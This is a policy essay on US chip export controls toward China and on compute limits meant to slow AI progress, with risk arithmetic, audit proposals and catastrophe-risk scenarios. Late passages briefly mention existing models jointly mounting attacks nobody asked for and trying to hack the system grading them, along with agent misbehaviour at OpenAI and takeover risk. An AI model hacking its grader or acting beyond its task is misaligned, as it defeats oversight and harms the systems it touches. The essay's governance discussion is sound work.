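Export controls could make AI safer even if they make Chinese labs less careful, provided they keep the most dangerous models out of those labs for long enough. They could also make AI more dangerous without changing how careful Chinese labs are, if American labs use a longer lead to take more risks. Premise 4 therefore depends as much on American labs, which can buy the chips, as on Chinese labs.

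### The safety case

In October 2022, a week after the first controls, poppinfresh asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how they would affect the risk of global catastrophe (*The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, 2022). The replies already covered much of today's debate. Some commenters saw a benefit in having fewer competitors and in making OpenAI or DeepMind more likely to build the first very powerful AI, since both at least took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Others expected the controls to increase the chance of war and make China push harder to catch up. One pointed out that if China stopped depending on American chips, the US could no longer use them as leverage to demand safety standards.

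The controls have not obviously reduced the number of competitors, since CNAS still counts at least seven in China. They seem to slow Chinese labs down, and Moonshot forecasts longer waits between models. The delay is useful because Chinese labs usually publish their weights. When an American company puts safeguards on a model that is good at hacking, everyone else can use the time before an open model matches it to fix the flaws in their software.

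Supporters also hope the controls will give the leader a big enough lead that it can give up part of it to work on safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of Situational Awareness, makes an early version of this argument, claiming that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race would force both sides to throw caution aside. Anthropic wants Washington to stop distillation and evasion of the export controls, and thinks that doing so could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Jensen and colleagues' model supports the argument only when the leader's advantage is very large.

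### What a nine-to-one advantage would buy

Parrack (2026) gives the fullest version of the slack argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the American lab may be only 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is consistent with Gan's assumption. The American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and protecting its models from theft.

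In Gan's scenario, an American lab with 100 units of compute puts 50 into capability research and 5 into safety. A Chinese counterpart that divides its compute the same way has about 14 units for capability research. If the American lab cut its capability research to 14 units, it could move the other 36 to safety work, which would grow from 5 units to 41.

Parrack thinks a slower pace might not delay the US much in the end. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The US could also keep deploying AI while it slowed research. If China had 1 unit of compute and the US had 9, and each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

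Nine to one is within the range of other estimates, which run from about six to one, based on RAND's 2025 figures, to the twenty to one implied by Liang Wenfeng's remark to investors. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander put the ratio at ten to one and thought it was worth a lead of one to two years. The lead in actual models is shorter, at six to nine months by Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Copying probably explains part of the difference, and Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can distil American models or steal their weights. Even then, the controls would retain some value, because China would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale.

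Export controls account for only part of the American advantage in compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two possible policies. In one, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. In the other, the US stops selling H200 chips to China and enforces its rules on smuggled and rented chips. The table shows how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese companies under each policy.

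| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Even under the looser policy, the US keeps several times China's compute for the rest of the decade. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, tighter controls that raise the US advantage from 7 to 12 times China's compute in 2027 make American labs about 30 per cent faster relative to Chinese ones. This adds meaningfully to the American labs' slack, but most of that slack would exist without the tighter controls.

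A single American lab's advantage is more fragile. Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not. If an American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese labs, the four would have more than the American lab if they pooled theirs.

### Do leaders slow down when they can?

An American lab that cut its capability research to 14 units would keep up with its Chinese counterpart, but it would move at little more than half the speed of its American rivals. American labs could therefore slow down together without falling behind China, but one lab can't slow down much alone. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that the fiercest pressure on American companies since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another, although the companies often say that China leaves them no choice but to race.

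There is little evidence that being ahead has made labs slow down. OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2025, when its lead over Chinese models was longer. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace only in September 2026, after Chinese labs had narrowed the gap in hacking ability. Incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face explain that call much better than the size of the lead does.

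A lead may matter more to governments, which can make every lab slow down at once. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks believe the US can risk slowing down only if China does too. If Congress agrees, tighter export controls might win votes for an American slowdown that would otherwise fail.

However, supporters of the controls often oppose regulation at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the tech industry has used the race with China to promote policies including both export controls and lighter regulation. A politician who backs the controls because America must win at all costs is unlikely to use the lead to slow down.

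The US may also be able to slow down with a smaller lead over China than the compute figures suggest. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slower American labs would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Chinese progress would then slow too, to the extent that it depends on copying.

### The urge to catch up

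The evidence that a chip shortage itself makes Chinese labs careless is weak, because most of the safety work they visibly leave out needs few chips. Export controls might still lead the labs to take more risks by giving them and their government a stronger reason to catch up.

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state for resources, and so more inclined to follow its priorities, which include stronger AI. That seems likely, but this dependence could help safety as well as harm it. Chinese labs already run the chatbot tests their regulator requires, and a state with more power over them could also require tests for hacking or loss of control.

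*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". It says that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening, and that the controls may have contributed by pushing China to build cheap, open models. On OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models.

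Those numbers show that Chinese models are popular, which has a lot to do with price. The controls may still have worked, because the gap might have closed faster if Chinese labs had been able to buy more chips. Moonshot's dependence on rented chips suggests that it would have.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China is racing as hard as it can. After Washington approved limited sales of H200s, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them, even though they were better than the available Chinese chips. This is good evidence for their view, but it also weakens the claim that the controls made China race more recklessly, because the Chinese government was willing to slow its own labs down to help its chipmakers. So far, there is more evidence that China is trying to catch up in chipmaking than that it has become more willing to take risks with AI.

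### Should anyone call export controls "AI safety"?

In 2026, Zilan Qian and another AI policy writer debated whether export controls count as AI safety. Qian argued that they don't in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, the reply, summarizes Qian's main claim as being that Americans make it harder to promote AI safety in China and elsewhere by equating the two. Qian described American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls and assumed they would support it.

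The reply concedes much of this. Export controls create winners and losers, so Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to help with them. Containing China does hamper cooperation somewhat, and preventing Chinese companies from building frontier models hampers it unnecessarily, because current models seem well below the threshold for danger. Qian's claim could hold even if the controls reduce some risks, because calling them "safety" in a meeting with Chinese officials could still be a mistake.

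The remaining disagreement is about how much the controls reduce cooperation. The reply argues that the effect is small, partly because different organisations do the two kinds of work. Washington and RAND work on the controls, while METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese labs. The reply compares this with nuclear policy, where countries can block the spread of weapons and still cooperate on power station safety. It argues that doing both is best, but that containment alone is better than engagement alone.

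The nuclear comparison also supports Qian's side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, and the chip controls offer China nothing comparable. The concession about danger is also less convincing now, given how well GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's Astra did in hacking tests. Limits on Chinese frontier models now have a clearer safety purpose than the reply granted.

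### What has happened to the safety talks

Official AI talks between the US and China have not closely tracked the chip export controls. The two governments held a dialogue in May 2024, a year and a half after the controls took effect, and then held none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. The American trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls at that summit, and Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer treats easing them as a top priority. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits the renewed interest in talks to Anthropic's Mythos, whose abilities had changed people's expectations. Alarm about the model seems to have done more to revive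 the talks than any change in chip policy.

Distrust over the controls affects how Beijing approaches the safety talks. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that such talks could become another way to contain China. In July, Xi called for AI to stay under human control but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, says American and Chinese researchers also have fewer chances to meet.

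In September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US issued its rule on rented chips in November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. But Xiao also criticises Beijing for never publicly saying what it wants from the talks, which American chip policy does not explain.

Informal contacts between Chinese and Western groups have survived the chip controls. The groups have held about a dozen meetings since 2023, after the controls began. Some of the Chinese public is also willing to listen to people who support the controls. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how AI Era, an influential WeChat account, faithfully summarised an essay by Dario Amodei on the dangers of AI. The summary called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters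 of the controls. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the officials who negotiate for China are as willing to listen.

The controls have probably made cooperation harder without preventing it. The size of that loss depends on what the two governments would have agreed to without the controls. Campbell considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and narrower cooperation on the worst risks possible (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026). Narrow cooperation could include the emergency contact points Xiao proposes, which even hostile governments have reason to want. The loss would be far greater if the controls ruined a real chance of a mutual slowdown.

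Anthropic thinks a longer American lead would help its efforts to talk with Chinese experts about safety. This might be true if the longer lead gave China less hope of winning a race. But it would also make any agreement that preserves the lead less attractive to China.

### How much carelessness the controls can afford

Some assumed numbers show how careless Chinese labs could become before the controls did more harm than good. Suppose that the danger comes from whichever lab is first to build a certain very powerful model. Let q be the chance that a restricted Chinese lab gets there first, R the chance that it then causes a disaster, and L the chance that an American lab causes one if it gets there first. The total risk is

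qR + (1 − q)L

If q is 30 per cent, R is 30 per cent and L is 20 per cent, the Chinese lab contributes 9 percentage points of risk and the American lab 14, for a total of 23. If the controls halve q to 15 per cent, the Chinese lab contributes more risk than before only if R more than doubles, to above 60 per cent.

Total risk can rise even if the Chinese lab's contribution does not, because the American lab now comes first more often and its contribution rises from 14 points to 17. To keep the total at 23, R can rise only to 40 per cent. When the controls halve q and leave L unchanged, the break-even point for the Chinese lab's risk is 2R − L, where R is its risk before the controls. That risk can therefore double without raising the total only if the American lab is perfectly safe. If both labs are equally dangerous to begin with, any increase in the Chinese lab's risk raises the total.

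| | Chance that the Chinese lab is first | Its risk (R) | American lab's risk (L) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30% | 30% | 20% | 23% |
| Controls, no change in behaviour | 15% | 30% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Chinese lab less careful | 15% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
| Chinese lab twice as dangerous | 15% | 60% | 20% | 26% |
| Chinese lab twice as dangerous, American lab safer | 15% | 60% | 15% | 21.8% |
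| Chinese lab unchanged, American lab less careful | 15% | 30% | 25% | 25.8% |

The American lab's behaviour matters most in this example. With the controls in place it comes first 85 per cent of the time, so a one-point change in its risk affects the total nearly six times as much as a one-point change in the Chinese lab's. If the American lab uses its lead to improve safety and lowers L to 15 per cent, the controls reduce the total even though the Chinese lab has become twice as dangerous. The controls increase the total if the American lab uses its lead to go faster and L rises to 25 per cent, even when the Chinese lab is no less careful than before.

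It may also be optimistic to assume that export controls would halve q, the Chinese lab's chance of winning. In the contest that Jensen and colleagues model, if performance follows the square root of compute, a Chinese lab wins 35 per cent of the time against one American lab with 3.5 times its compute. Doubling the American advantage lowers this to 27 per cent, and R could then rise only from 30 to about 33 per cent before the total got worse. To halve the Chinese lab's chance, the American lab would need more than 22 times its compute. But this kind of contest gives labs that are far behind a good chance of winning, and in a real race a lead of a few months might be decisive.

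The calculation changes again if the second lab to build the model can also cause a disaster. Suppose that both labs are certain to build it eventually and that their risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 44 per cent, whichever builds it first. Controls that delay the Chinese lab but raise its risk to 40 per cent increase the total to 52 per cent. Delay lowers the total only if people use the extra time to reduce the risk. If better defences and shared safety methods cut the Chinese lab's risk to 20 per cent by the time it builds the model, the total falls to 36 per cent.

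### Access with conditions

The US could restrict chips in ways that are less likely to make Chinese labs careless. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. Chinese labs would be less short of compute, and the US could still cut them off. Cloud companies could also ask for safety test results before renting out a large cluster. It acknowledges that Chinese companies or their government would probably find the arrangement condescending, but prefers it to the present policy.

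Monitoring would be difficult because a cloud company can easily see how many chips a customer uses, but would have to look at code and data to tell whether a training run was dangerous. Google runs both a large cloud business and a frontier lab, so Chinese companies would hesitate to show it their methods. They could also take their riskiest work elsewhere unless the US closed other routes to compute. Rhodium Group says any coherent policy, loose or strict, first requires ending smuggling and unregulated remote access.

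Another approach, which the US already uses to some extent, is to sell chips on condition that the buyer behaves well. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes a Reuters report saying that rules issued in January 2026 require Chinese buyers to show "sufficient security procedures" and promise not to use the chips for military purposes. Neither condition requires buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but the rules could fill that gap by requiring them to run such tests and publish the results.

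Conditions on sales are harder to enforce than conditions on rentals, because the seller can't switch off a chip that is already in China. According to Chatham House, the proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that chips stay in authorised locations. That would help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't show what owners are doing with their chips. Sales also reduce the American lead. McGuire, a security expert quoted by AlterNet, warned that the approved sales would triple the computing power China adds in a year.

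A condition on chip sales also has no force if the buyer doesn't want the chips. Chinese companies had yet to complete the purchases, following guidance from Beijing. The US might have won more concessions in exchange for its chips in 2022, when Chinese labs depended on them more and Beijing was less determined to do without them.

The US could also exempt compute that Chinese labs rent only for safety tests, but these tests need so few chips that the exemption would do little good. Monitoring needs more chips, but it has to run alongside the models being monitored, so it would be hard to exempt separately.

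### Threatening trade to get a mutual slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the US should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade, so that China has a reason to accept a deal under which both countries slow down. China could end that pressure by agreeing to the deal, but it has no similar way to end the present chip controls.

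A mutual slowdown would also reduce the risk from both countries' labs. In the example above, a slowdown that cut R and L by a quarter each would lower the total risk from 23 to about 17 per cent without changing who came first. That is a larger reduction than the controls achieve anywhere in the table.

The plan depends on China fearing the threat and believing that the US would ease the pressure after a deal, and both are in doubt. China has already turned down better chips for the sake of self-reliance, and it could retaliate because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. It may also doubt that the US would ease the pressure, because many supporters of the present controls want them for military or commercial reasons, which would remain after China had slowed down.

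Thorbecke opposes trading chip access for promises about risks that threaten everyone. Keeping safety talks separate from trade makes sense for sharing test methods or reporting accidents, which require little sacrifice from either side. A mutual slowdown would require large sacrifices from both, and it is hard to see either agreeing to one without some pressure or reward. The US could keep trade disputes out of talks on the smaller measures and save its leverage for negotiating a slowdown.

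### Where policy stands in December 2026

The US government has recently moved towards stricter enforcement. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule on rented chips, although the Commerce Department issued it. On 23 November, Commerce also blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia. None of these measures requires Chinese labs to do anything about safety or provides for lifting the restrictions if they do.

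Rhodium Group doubts that Trump will commit fully to either deals or strict enforcement, because of fears of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of tech leaders in the White House. It thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely. That could be bad for safety, because China would still have reasons to distrust American proposals and build its own chips, while enough American compute might get through to prevent a comfortable American lead.

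If Chinese chip production grows quickly, strict enforcement of export controls would give the US 12 times China's compute in 2027 but only 5 times in 2030. An American government that wanted to use the lead to improve safety might have only a few years to do so.

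## Compute limits meant to improve safety

Chip export controls hold back one country's labs, but other proposals would limit every leading lab at once to give safety research time to catch up. The idea has support inside the labs. Lifland and colleagues report that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

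Nobody has settled how to limit compute in a way that improves safety. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a better one first. A compute limit could be one of these flawed mechanisms if a shortage of chips makes labs careless, depending on what exactly the rule limits.

### Four kinds of limit

A government could cap a lab's total compute, cap the share that goes to capability research, set a minimum share for safety, or tax chips and spend the money on safety research. The table applies each rule to a lab with 100 units of compute, divided as in Gan's scenario. It assumes that the lab spreads any loss or gain evenly over the uses the rule leaves free. For the tax, it also assumes that the lab's spending stays the same and the government spends all the revenue on compute for safety research.

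| | Capability research | Safety work | Customers | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| Total compute capped at 50 units | 25 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 50 |
| Capability research capped at 25% | 25 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 100 |
| At least 25% for safety | 39.5 | 25 | 35.5 | 100 |
| 10% chip tax, spent on safety | 45.5 | 13.6 | 40.9 | 100 |

Only the cap on total compute makes safety teams compete for a smaller total. The tax leaves the lab with 91 units, so its own safety team may lose a little compute, but the revenue pays for twice as much safety compute as the lab had before.

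A cap on capability research also reduces what a lab can gain by taking chips from its safety team. Under a cap on total compute, those chips can help the lab build a stronger model and compete with its rivals. A lab that has already reached its limit on capability research can't use them that way. It could still sell time on the chips to customers, and in 2026 Google's own researchers lost chips to customers.

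Even the cap on total compute is less harmful to safety than the simple argument suggests. If it applies to all leading labs, it doesn't push any of them behind the others, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, identical labs can end up safer with less compute. But the cap is a wasteful way to slow capability research, because it also leaves less compute for testing and monitoring.

### Capping capability research

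Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI, offer the most detailed plan for the second kind of rule. In their invented example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a lab's compute. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Classifiers that block misuse and research that doesn't improve capability, mostly safety research, each rise from 4 to 11 per cent.

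Suppose a government instead cut the same lab's total compute until capability research fell to the same 20 units. If the lab cut every use of compute by the same proportion, it would have about 30 units left, with 1.2 for safety research. Dean and Larsen's rule slows capability research just as much but leaves safety researchers with nine times as much compute.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself so fast that its abilities rise sharply. Gan's assumptions give a similar answer. With compute doubling every six months, going from 66 to 15 per cent would stretch 18 months of development to about 27.

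The lab's continued chip purchases limit the delay. At that rate of growth, 15 per cent of its compute in about 13 months will equal 66 per cent of its compute today. For a longer delay, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or also limit the lab's total compute.

Dean and Larsen say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

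Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more hopeful about a short delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it well. He stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and proposes three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its rivals decide. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders this. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

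Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, thinks the safety problem is harder than that. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A domestic cap could still be a useful start. If America has nine times China's compute, as Parrack estimates, American labs have some room to slow down together.

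Another approach is to limit what training produces. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Labs would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This rule wouldn't take chips away from anyone, so it wouldn't hurt safety work. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says this later stage alone might be enough to turn today's models into superhuman AI researchers, but still favours the limit as one part of a larger set of rules.

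### Checking how labs use their chips

Capping a share requires someone to measure it. Dean and Larsen propose verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular public reports of how a lab divides its compute, checked by an outside auditor. Dean and Larsen describe four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips. For research, the log records who owns the job, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs it started.
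2. The lab converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs into those that improve capability and those that don't. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. The lab publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it says don't improve capability. A random draw picks the projects, and those that use more compute are more likely to come up.
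4. The auditor checks the report.

The random sample would catch large-scale cheating more easily than small-scale. If a lab mislabelled a tenth of the compute in this category, there would be a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from the mislabelled part. If it mislabelled a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the lab's own description.

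Compute limits are harder to enforce when a lab hides some of its compute. The lab could rent chips without reporting them, or do research with a model that it supposedly runs for customers and then use the results internally. Some customers also have agreements that stop the lab from keeping transcripts, so an auditor couldn't read what the model did for them.

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when labs have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a lab's total compute, a lab under a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent for capability research. Under the square-root assumption, it would then move about 18 per cent faster than the rule intends. The cap would be weaker but still useful, though a rival that followed the rule exactly would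 be at a real disadvantage.

Almost any other pacing rule would need similar checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a rule that makes labs wait before using a new model internally. An auditor would have to account for all of a lab's chips to make sure that none was running the forbidden model. Even a rule that only required monitoring would fail if labs could switch it off on undisclosed chips.

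The disclosures would also help show whether scarcity hurts safety work, since reports from several labs every two weeks would provide far more evidence than Anthropic's figures for a single week.

In November 2026, Lifland was still proposing the disclosures as a first step for companies, so a cap in January 2027 would at first have to rely largely on trust.

### Telling safety research from capability research

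The auditor's hardest job would be to separate safety research from capabilities work. A lab under a cap would have an incentive to label work that improves both as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to be right in every case. They want a definition that still slows AI progress when companies try to get around it, and that experts can apply without much disagreement.

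Like Dean and Larsen, they would therefore rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Work that uses little compute hardly matters under either approach, so it isn't worth arguing about how to classify small experiments.

A cap that covers too many uses of compute would also restrict safety work. Alignment training that also improves the product would count towards the cap and compete with capability research for a much smaller amount of compute. If the cap lowered the total for both from 66 units to 15 and the lab cut everything evenly, this training would lose 77 per cent of its compute. A lab in a race might cut it by more. The argument that scarcity harms safety would then apply to this training, even though the lab had as many chips as before.

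Westover and Sheffield mention that regulators could simplify the definition of capability research by including even narrow safety research. That would make cheating harder, but it would put nearly all safety research under the cap. A better compromise might be a separate, capped compute allowance for research that serves both safety and capabilities, which labs couldn't use for ordinary capability research.

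Gan's model roughly estimates how much the classification matters when a regulator fixes the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research doesn't also advance capability, catastrophe risk under the regulator's rule is within 0.15 percentage points of the risk under the best constant rule tested. If it does, the risk can be up to 5.9 points higher than under a rule chosen with that knowledge. Learning whether safety research advances capability would eliminate this 5.9-point gap, but learning whether it is weak or strong wouldn't reduce the gap at all.

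### Who should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two sources by imagining a regulator who wants to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Without intervention, the scenario has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the starting share of 5 per cent, eight months of learning cuts the remaining danger in half. The regulator may deprive customers of at most about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the period. It also can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival might overtake the lab.

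If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers and the shares stay constant, the regulator can raise safety's share to 14.8 per cent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58 per cent. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and is back at 5 per cent by the middle of the lab's progress. Early safety work protects against more of the danger to come, and it takes chips from customers when losing them matters least, because the models running on those chips are still relatively weak.

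This policy cuts the risk by almost a third without slowing capability research. In a milder version of the scenario, it cuts the risk from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. In both cases, it roughly halves the cumulative hazard over the whole period.

These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The productivity of safety research, like the 75 per cent, comes from a judgment in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan interprets it to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. If a year of safety research would teach people much less than that, the policy would also achieve much less. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, and that its only lab obeys the regulator.

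Taking chips from capability research has the usual effects of a slowdown: more time to learn and longer exposure to existing models. Customers also have to wait for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. If customers could use those chips immediately, the delay harms them a lot, and in Gan's model they should accept lower service now to free chips for safety. If they couldn't, the delay harms them little, and capability research should give up chips as well. Which case applies depends on whether customers could use about 64 per cent of all compute after the period ends.

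The table shows the lowest risk Gan found for larger sacrifices by customers, starting from 75 per cent. In the last two columns, the regulator may take chips from both customers and capability research.

| Services customers give up | Customers pay for everything | Research may pay too, customers can use freed chips | Research may pay too, customers can't use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months' worth | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
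| 6 months' worth | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 12 months' worth | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The added benefit of slowing capability research grows from almost nothing to a great deal as the sacrifice the regulator can ask for increases. Even the lowest figure requires a delay of only about five months.

The answer also depends on how the lab initially divides its compute. When capability research takes more than about 64 per cent, losing one percentage point barely slows it, and the compute should come from research however much customers could use. Leading labs may now be past that point. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62 per cent in 2025. Those figures include free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent. They still give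 some support to Dean and Larsen's plan to take the chips from capability research, but Gan's model gives less support to their plan to let customers have most of those chips.

### Minimum shares for safety

A minimum share for safety would be easier to explain to the public than a cap on capability research. Gan cites deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who in 2024 called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In Gan's scenario, a third of research compute would be about 18 units, almost four times what the lab gives to safety. But a budget also includes staff, so a company could meet this target partly by hiring people.

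ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a minimum that takes effect later. ECI is an index of AI capability kept by Epoch AI, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The figure of 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital costs. The threshold of 205 also starts from a nuclear comparison. The Chernobyl disaster did about $700 billion of damage and the costliest AI attack so far perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion. That is a difference of roughly seven doublings, and ptd counts every five points on the index as a doubling of danger.

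ptd admits that this is a very loose way to set a rule. The share of a reactor's cost that goes to concrete and backup pumps is weak evidence of how much compute safety research can use well. The threshold also comes late, only five points below the level at which one forecast expects AI to outperform top experts in everything. ptd says the number is obviously not enough, but defends it as something companies might accept and governments could later tighten.

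Extra compute would also bring diminishing returns. By Gan's formula, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 per cent speeds up learning by only 62 per cent. A lab could also take all the extra chips from those serving customers and develop stronger models as fast as before. That helps explain why, in Gan's model of racing labs, a 25 per cent minimum cut the risk far less than a slowdown did.

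A minimum share for safety research, like a cap on capability research, also depends on separating safety work from capability work. Labs would want to count product improvements as safety work, and auditors would have to stop them. OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent to its Superalignment team shows what can happen when nobody defines the total or checks the result. A useful rule would state which chips count, over what period, and whether a lab can put off its contribution until the end of that period.

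### A tax on chips

Charles Jones, the economist who modelled how societies divide research between consumption and saving lives, also wrote a 2025 paper on how much to spend on reducing AI risk. Gan reports that Jones ends it by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the main type of AI chip, should fund safety research.

Even a small tax would raise a lot of money by the standards of safety research. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 1 per cent tax on that would raise $500 million, a hundred times Scott Alexander's estimate of what the testing nonprofit METR spends in a year. If OpenAI bought 1 per cent fewer chips as a result, its research would slow by only about half a per cent.

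A tax high enough to slow AI noticeably could make labs either more careful or less careful, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. But the model doesn't include how the government spends the revenue. If it spends the money well, total safety work can grow even when each lab cuts its own.

Outside researchers can't completely replace a lab's own safety staff. They can't monitor its internal agents, and they can study its newest models only if it gives them access. A chip tax would therefore work better alongside something like Amodei's embedded evaluators. The tax's main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a job inside a lab counts as safety or capability research. Officials would still have to choose which outside projects to fund, but applicants would have less reason than a capped lab to disguise capability work as safety research.

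### Does safety research need stronger models?

One objection to all these limits is that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, so a lab that builds them later will learn about their dangers later. The objection was strong a few years ago. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks and studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment risks. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

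The break-in at Hugging Face supports Amodei's argument. Existing models can work together on attacks nobody asked for and try to hack the system that grades them, so researchers have plenty to study without building stronger ones. A compute cap leaves these models available, and a cap on capability research can give safety teams more chips to study them.

However, what researchers learn might not apply to the next generation of models. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a much more capable model may misbehave in ways that no current model can. In Gan's model, this would justify shifting safety work, relative to customer service, towards the end of the period only if stronger models made safety research more than about three times as productive. Even that might not be enough, because the lab would be learning after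 much of the danger had passed.

Safety research might also be so unproductive that extra time hardly helps. If it were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, taking a chip from capability research would reduce risk less than taking one from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning. This is a better reason to doubt pacing than the lack of stronger models. If labs spent a year with ample chips and current models and learned almost nothing, another slow year would probably achieve little.

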